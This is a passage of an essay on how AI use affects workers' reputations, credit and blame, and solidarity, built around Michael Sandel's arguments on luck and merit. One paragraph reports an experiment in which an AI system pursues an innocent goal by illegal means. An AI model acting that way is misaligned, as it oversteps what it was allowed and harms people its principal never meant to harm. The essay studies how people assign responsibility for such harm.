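Colleagues, by contrast, can discourage AI use. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* that AI can make people more productive but damage how others see them. In experiments summarised in a poster of the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. They were right, and in a hiring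 task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, observers judged AI users more harshly even than people who used other software, and the penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found the same thing when reviewers judged identical computer code. Those who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, though, people were criticized far less for using AI on practical tasks such as writing code than on social ones, where using it suggested that they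 didn't care. The most likely explanation is that the researchers asked about different things. A reviewer can think that an engineer did nothing wrong by using AI and still consider her slightly less competent.

The penalty may affect behaviour as well as ratings. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, coworkers formed a low opinion of colleagues they saw as dependent on AI and were less willing to help them.

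In baseball, teammates looked down on players who didn't take the pills. In offices, bosses criticise employees who don't use AI and colleagues look down on those who do, so an employee can lose either way. The hiring penalty came from people who didn't use AI, and they are becoming rarer, so the disapproval of users may fade. But when 1,030 people rated advertisements for family doctors in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, they thought doctors who said they used AI were less warm and less competent, and younger participants reacted more strongly. Younger people probably use AI more, which suggests that familiarity isn't reducing the disapproval.

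### More blame than credit

Using an AI assistant changes what people deserve for the result, as well as what others think of them. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people deserve credit for something good only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice, whereas carelessness is enough for them to deserve blame for something bad. So someone who publishes a chatbot's text after a quick glance deserves blame if it is false but not credit if it is useful.

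Danaher, Nyholm and Savulescu, who are among the paper's coauthors, borrow the point about credit from the debate over enhancement. The paper connects this asymmetry to the achievement gap and gives a reason why credit can erode while blame grows.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They surveyed 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes it without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses a personalised one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turns out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in rating compared with writing the post without AI, and asterisks mark statistically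 significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard AI | Credit, personalised AI | Blame, standard AI | Blame, personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

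Using a standard assistant reduced the credit Robin received everywhere the researchers could measure it, but did not reduce the blame anywhere. Only the British participants clearly blamed Robin more for using AI. The result fits the asymmetry argument well, with two reservations. Participants gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one even when Robin used no AI, so part of the gap is about how people judge outcomes in general. Robin was also careless in every version, and might have kept more of the credit and escaped some of the blame by checking the post line by line.

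Robin did no more work on the day with the personalised model, but people seem to have given Robin credit for the earlier writing that the model learned from. We credit Omar in much the same way for a page he now recalls without trying, because he trained his memory for years.

Robin at least read the post quickly and decided to publish it. AI agents that carry out long tasks leave people with less to decide. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read about a person who gave an AI system an innocent goal, which the system then pursued by illegal means. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause of the harm than the person was, blamed it more, and thought it better able to foresee what would happen.

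Holding the AI system responsible seems reasonable as a judgement about causes, since the system picked the means. It is a much less satisfactory answer to who should explain what happened and put it right. When a dog bites a visitor, we expect the owner to answer for it. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, but it can't pay compensation or lose its job, so somebody else has to be answerable, usually the person who set the goal or the company that built the system.

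AI therefore enlarges responsibility most where a person could easily have used it or checked it, as with the engineer at Coinbase who ignored the tools, or Robin with the blog post. It blurs responsibility where a person delegates so much that nobody could have followed the work, as with the 535,000 lines of Bun's code. Sandel thinks it is a blessing that people can attribute part of what they are to nature, God or fortune. Someone whose agent has done harm may be tempted to blame the AI in the same way. If other people accept this, it will be an easier excuse than bad luck, because she chose to use the agent and could have given it less to do.

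## Solidarity and the luck of talent

Luck can excuse people for what they lack, and Sandel thinks it also gives them a reason to look after one another. People who know that chance helped make them healthy or rich know they could have ended up in someone else's place. In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel builds two arguments on this thought, one about people not knowing what will happen to them and the other about what they believe they deserve.

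### Ten people and a genetic test

People buy health and life insurance because they don't know when they will fall ill or die. The healthy end up paying for the sick, and people who live long pay for the families of those who die young. This works even if nobody feels any duty towards the others. But if a genetic test could reliably predict everyone's health, those who expected to stay well would stop buying insurance.

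Suppose ten people share an insurance pool. Medical care will cost the healthiest an average of $1,000 a year, the next $2,000, and so on up to $10,000 for the sickest. The total is $55,000, and since nobody knows their own expected cost, everyone pays $5,500. Then all ten take the test and learn their own figures. Assume that each will pay up to $1,000 a year more than their expected cost to be insured. None of the four healthiest will pay more than $5,000, so they leave, and the premium rises for the other six.

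| Round | Members | Their total cost | Premium each | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $55,000 | $5,500 | The four healthiest |
| 2 | 6 | $45,000 | $7,500 | The next two |
| 3 | 4 | $34,000 | $8,500 | The next one |
| 4 | 3 | $27,000 | $9,000 | Nobody |

The test has not changed anyone's health, and the ten people still cost $55,000 a year in total. But the healthiest can now buy cover elsewhere for little more than $1,000, while the sickest pays $3,500 more than before. Before the test, all ten would have had good reason to vote to stay together whatever it showed.

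Prediction alone breaks up the pool here, without any enhancement. The same thing would happen if the test measured blood pressure. A treatment that brought everybody's expected cost down to about $2,000 would hold the pool together, because nobody would gain much by leaving. Sandel uses insurance mainly as a comparison. He says that insurance markets only "mimic solidarity", and that perfect knowledge of genes would end the imitation just as perfect control over genes would erode actual solidarity.

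When Sandel wrote the essay, the US Senate had recently voted to prohibit genetic discrimination in health insurance. Congress passed a ban in 2008, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. It forbids health insurers to use genetic information when they set premiums or decide whom to cover, and forbids employers to use it in hiring and firing. The Act does not cover life insurance, Sandel's other example, or disability and long-term-care insurance.

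The Act also leaves a gap in health insurance. The insurer in the example charges every member the same premium, so it never discriminates, but the pool still shrinks because of what members know about themselves. A government can stop that by making membership compulsory or by paying for health care out of taxes. Healthy people then keep contributing whether or not they feel solidarity. But voters have to be willing to keep such a system, so it still matters why they should want to share.

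### Who has a claim on a talent?

Sandel asks why successful people owe anything to the least advantaged. He answers that they flourish because of natural talents they did nothing to produce, so it is "a mistake and a conceit" to think they are entitled to everything the market pays them. They should therefore share it with people who lack comparable gifts through no fault of their own. People who believed they had chosen their talents would no longer accept that they did nothing to produce them, and Sandel fears they would see those at the bottom as simply unfit.

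Sandel used the same idea against libertarians in his later book *Justice*. According to The Nation's *This Seeming Brow of Justice*, if Michael Jordan did not earn his prowess, that undermines the libertarian assumption that he owns himself and therefore whatever his talent brings in.

The argument owes a lot to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, sex or class. In effect, this puts everyone in the position of the ten people before the test. Rawls thinks they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off, a rule he calls the difference principle. He describes it as an agreement to "regard the distribution of natural assets as a common asset".

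Sandel attacked this step in his first book, *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). As Partisan Review (1984) explains, he accepted for the sake of argument that individuals don't deserve their talents, but denied that society must therefore own them. If you find a coin on the pavement, neither you nor the person next to you has earned it. To show that the community has a claim to people's talents, Rawls needs people to think of themselves as a "we", and Sandel thought the detached individuals in Rawls's theory couldn't do this.

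Sandel's own 2004 argument seems open to the same objection. He argues that because talents are good fortune, their owners must share the proceeds with the less fortunate, but he doesn't explain why the less fortunate have a better claim than anybody else. Calling talents gifts doesn't explain this either, because it is unclear who is owed something in return.

Sandel supplied the missing step in a 2025 interview with TIME, where he asked how anyone could make the case for a generous safety net without "some sense of mutual responsibility for one another". He thought fellow citizens have this responsibility because they share a history, traditions and identities. His full argument therefore needs both luck and community. A rich man's money is partly the result of luck, and he should share it with his fellow citizens in particular because they belong to the same community. Enhancement threatens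 only the claim about luck.

If people owe sacrifices only to those with whom they already feel a bond, redistribution will be hardest to justify in divided societies, which probably need it most. Sandel answers that people can build the bond. He told Acemoglu that democracies need public parks, municipal swimming pools, libraries and transport where rich and poor will meet. One of his favourite examples of something that keeps them apart is the luxury box at a sports stadium. He told Martin Sandbu, his former teaching assistant, that before such boxes became common, everyone queued for the same toilets, and "when it rained, everyone got wet". Sandbu (2026) reports in *The pessimist who became a prophet* that Sandel would stop companies from deducting the cost of these boxes from their taxes.

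Rawls did not object to improving talents. Sandel quotes his view that it is "in the interest of each to have greater natural assets", and that people choosing principles for their society would want the best genetic endowment for their descendants. If talents are a common asset, improving them is a sort of investment. Rawls's case for sharing would also still hold if enhancement were possible, because people who don't know their place in society don't know whether their parents will be able to pay for enhancement. Sandel has to rely instead on how enhancement would change what people believe about themselves.

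### Merit without biotechnology

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Sandel argues that successful people already have the attitude he had warned about, even without genetic enhancement. He also complains that meritocracy breaks its promise, as Spencer (2020) explains in *Merit, justice and liberalism*.

Only about 4 to 7 percent of Americans born in the poorest fifth of the population reach the richest fifth, and only about a third get as far as the middle. Sandel told TIME that Ivy League universities have more students from the richest 1 percent of families than from the poorer half of the country.

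Sandel thinks that even a perfect meritocracy would be corrosive, so he would reject a defender's reply that the solution is more meritocracy. If everyone had an equal chance, winners would have even more reason to think they deserved to win, and losers would have nobody to blame but themselves. In the interview with Acemoglu, he points out that Michael Young, who coined the word "meritocracy" in the late 1950s, meant it as a warning.

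He thinks politicians made this worse by telling people who were struggling to go to college. In *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (Sandel and Gardels, 2026), he calls such talk the "rhetoric of rising". It was insulting because it implied that anyone who didn't get a degree and then struggled had only themselves to blame. About 62 percent of Americans don't have a four-year degree.

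This makes the argument about enhancement less urgent in one way, because if solidarity weakened over several decades when nobody could choose their genes, biotechnology might weaken it only a little more. It is also hard to know how much the belief in merit contributed. Spencer reports Sandel's finding that "you deserve" appeared four times as often in The New York Times in 2018 as in 1981. Inequality grew over the same period, but people who had become richer for other reasons may have wanted a flattering explanation for their wealth.

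Sandel's best-known remedy is for elite universities to pick among qualified applicants by lottery, which he proposed again in a lecture that Nagelhout (2026), in *Askwith Education Forum Explores ‘The Tyranny of Merit’ In Education*, describes. An admissions lottery does roughly the reverse of embryo screening. It puts chance back into a process that everyone involved is trying to control, and students who got in by lot could hardly claim that they had earned the last step. They could still feel proud of having qualified, and Sandel would presumably want them to, since he told an audience at Harvard that young people should work hard on their talents and also acknowledge their luck. (Harvard Gazette's *Michael Sandel saw it coming* (2026) has his remarks.)

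### Reasons to share that don't depend on luck

Someone who is self-made still has reasons to help others. If she sees a child drowning, she has the same reason to help whether she inherited her ability to swim or spent years learning it. Hospitals treat injured climbers even if they were careless. In these cases a person's need is reason enough to help, and it would still be enough in a society where everybody had chosen their talents.

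But need can justify only a safety net. Once everyone has food, housing and medical care, it gives no reason to ask more of someone who earns $50 million a year. Luck does give a reason, because if his talent is a matter of luck, his claim to the $50 million is in doubt. So if people stopped seeing talent as luck, a decent minimum might survive while support for anything more generous declined.

People can also share because they regard each other as equals. Citizens who have the same vote and obey the same laws may think that none of them should have to beg or live at another's mercy, however the differences in income arose. Unlike Sandel's reason for sharing, this one does not require telling people that they are being helped because they lack gifts, which is a little insulting. Sandel has moved towards this view, since his recent work is largely about respect. He could still plausibly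 say that people who think they made themselves will find it harder to see others as equals. But luck would then matter because recognizing it keeps the successful modest, and no longer because it puts them in debt to others.

Enhanced people would also still owe their talents partly to luck. Clara, whose parents picked her embryo for its memory genes, didn't choose her parents or their wealth. Leo chose to buy his memory drug, but he was lucky to have the money and to live when the drug was for sale. The argument from luck therefore applies to both of them, even though their talents were chosen.

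Sandel thinks successful people overlook the role of luck. Sandbu describes how Sandel's undergraduates insist that they got into Harvard through hard work alone. Sandel then asks the 800 or so students in the hall to raise a hand if they are their parents' first or only child. Between 75 and 80 percent do, and there is an audible gasp. More than half of American children are second-born or later, so the firstborn are heavily over-represented. Part of the surplus may come from students coming from small families, but family size is also a matter of luck. Nearly all the students already knew their own birth order, but it took a question to make them see its significance. The exercise supports Sandel's view, and it also suggests that reminding successful people of their luck takes little effort.

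Finally, enhancement might narrow the gaps that make sharing necessary. In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer hoped that genetics would rescue "the losers in that chromosomal lottery", and he counted 50 million Americans with IQs below 90 among them. If a safe treatment helped people with the least ability the most, a supporter of solidarity would have to think hard before refusing it. Most people who can now afford embryo screening are not the people Sinsheimer had in mind, but a government could pay for everyone's screening.

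In this case, Sandel worries about whoever is left behind. He quotes James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who said he would call real stupidity a disease and would like to "get rid of" whatever holds back the lowest 10 percent. Watson meant to help, but if nearly everyone accepted such a treatment, the few who refused it or for whom it failed might get less sympathy than they do now. But any successful treatment could have a similar effect, and the people it helped would still be better off. It would be odd to keep many people disadvantaged so that others sympathize with them.

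### Do AI assistants help the weakest workers most?

An AI assistant is cheap compared with IVF, and it gives novices and experts the same help. If novices gain more from it, AI would narrow the differences in what people can do, whether or not their beliefs about merit change.

The best-known evidence comes from customer support, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service, while the most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their service fell slightly. Suppose a novice who resolves two issues an hour improves by 30 percent, and an expert who resolves three doesn't improve. The gap between them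 would fall from 1 issue an hour to 0.4.

The researchers suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. This makes talent a common asset in a literal sense, except that the company owns it. The best agents supplied much of the skill, and Rawls and Sandel didn't have to consider whether people in that position should get anything for it. The 2026 experiment on education and AI, in which less educated people learned modestly more if they had used AI, also suggests that assistants can help the weaker party most.

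Customer support may be unusually favourable to beginners, because many customers ask the same questions and somebody has usually found a good answer already. The Bun port depended more on experience. A beginner with the same AI model would have had trouble choosing the instructions or judging whether 535,000 lines of translated code were good enough to use. One example can't establish a pattern, but experienced people would probably gain more in jobs that consist mainly of directing the AI and checking its work.

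Narrower gaps among people with jobs also don't help people who never get hired. If novices with an assistant can handle more customers, the company may need fewer of them. In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Balcazar writes that unemployment from AI seems so far to have affected only early-career workers, the group that gained most in the customer-support study. Both findings can be true because the study measured how well agents worked, not how many the company later hired.

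Balcazar, a fellow of the Institute for the Future of Work, expects AI to weaken solidarity by dividing workers' interests. Because it supports some jobs and undermines others, he doubts that workers will form a united front against it. Power would then concentrate at the top, and redistribution would become harder to win just as more people needed it. Sandel's explanation is different: the winners refuse to share because they think they earned their success. The failure to organise that Balcazar describes could happen even if everyone were humble. A survey could help to distinguish the two explanations by asking people who have gained from AI, and who oppose a tax on the gains, why they oppose it.

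### A meritocracy with fewer places

In Commonweal's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy* (2026), Tom De Luca predicts that AI will make meritocracy harsher. He argues that if AI destroys as many jobs as some people expect, success will be open only to an ever-shrinking elite, who will still justify their position by merit. He calls this "hyper-meritocracy". He borrows the political theorist John Schaar's 1967 point that a race that looks fair is unforgiving, because the losers can blame only themselves, and that it persuades the winners that they are better than ordinary people.

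He also expects a revolt against it, this time including the well educated. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries that half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as finance, law and software are at risk. Graduates who took the advice to get a degree would then face what workers without degrees have faced for decades.

AI probably can't both strengthen the belief in merit and provoke a revolt against it for very long. Young lawyers who did everything right and still can't find work are unlikely to believe that effort is rewarded, and their parents will have doubts too. De Luca's forecast of a revolt therefore seems more convincing than his forecast of a stronger belief in merit, though both depend on job losses far larger than any so far.

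AI could make the role of luck in pay easier to see. Sandel told Acemoglu that LeBron James and Stephen Curry are also lucky to live in a society that pays for basketball, whereas people in Renaissance Italy cared more about fresco painting. Acemoglu added that being a good lawyer may now matter less than being a skilled programmer because of what the economy happens to value. An AI system that writes good code could reverse that ranking in a few years, even if programmers stayed just as talented and hard-working. Someone who sees this happen to a friend should find it harder to believe that pay measures merit.

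Sandel's recent remarks suggest that sharing the money from AI wouldn't be enough. He distinguishes distributive justice, which concerns income and wealth, from contributive justice, which concerns whether people get respect for what they contribute. He told Acemoglu that a country could tax the rich heavily and still honour hedge-fund managers far more than teachers or carers. Acemoglu said that a universal basic income, or shares in technology companies, wouldn't necessarily restore contributive justice to people who had lost their jobs to AI, and Sandel shared his concern. Sandel prefers AI that makes workers more productive. Such AI would protect esteem better than a cheque, but only while people's work is still worth paying for. If it no longer is, people would have to earn respect in other ways, such as raising children or looking after elderly parents, which societies already need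 and mostly don't pay for.

The insurance argument also applies to AI, although this is an inference, since Sandel made the argument only about genes. Nobody yet knows whose work AI will take over, so a lawyer, a programmer and a nurse are in a similar position to the ten people before the test. All three have a selfish reason to support a scheme that would compensate whoever loses their job. Once it becomes clear whose jobs are safe, the people who hold them will be like the healthy members of the pool and will have to decide whether to keep paying for the others. A compulsory scheme would be much easier to agree on before then.
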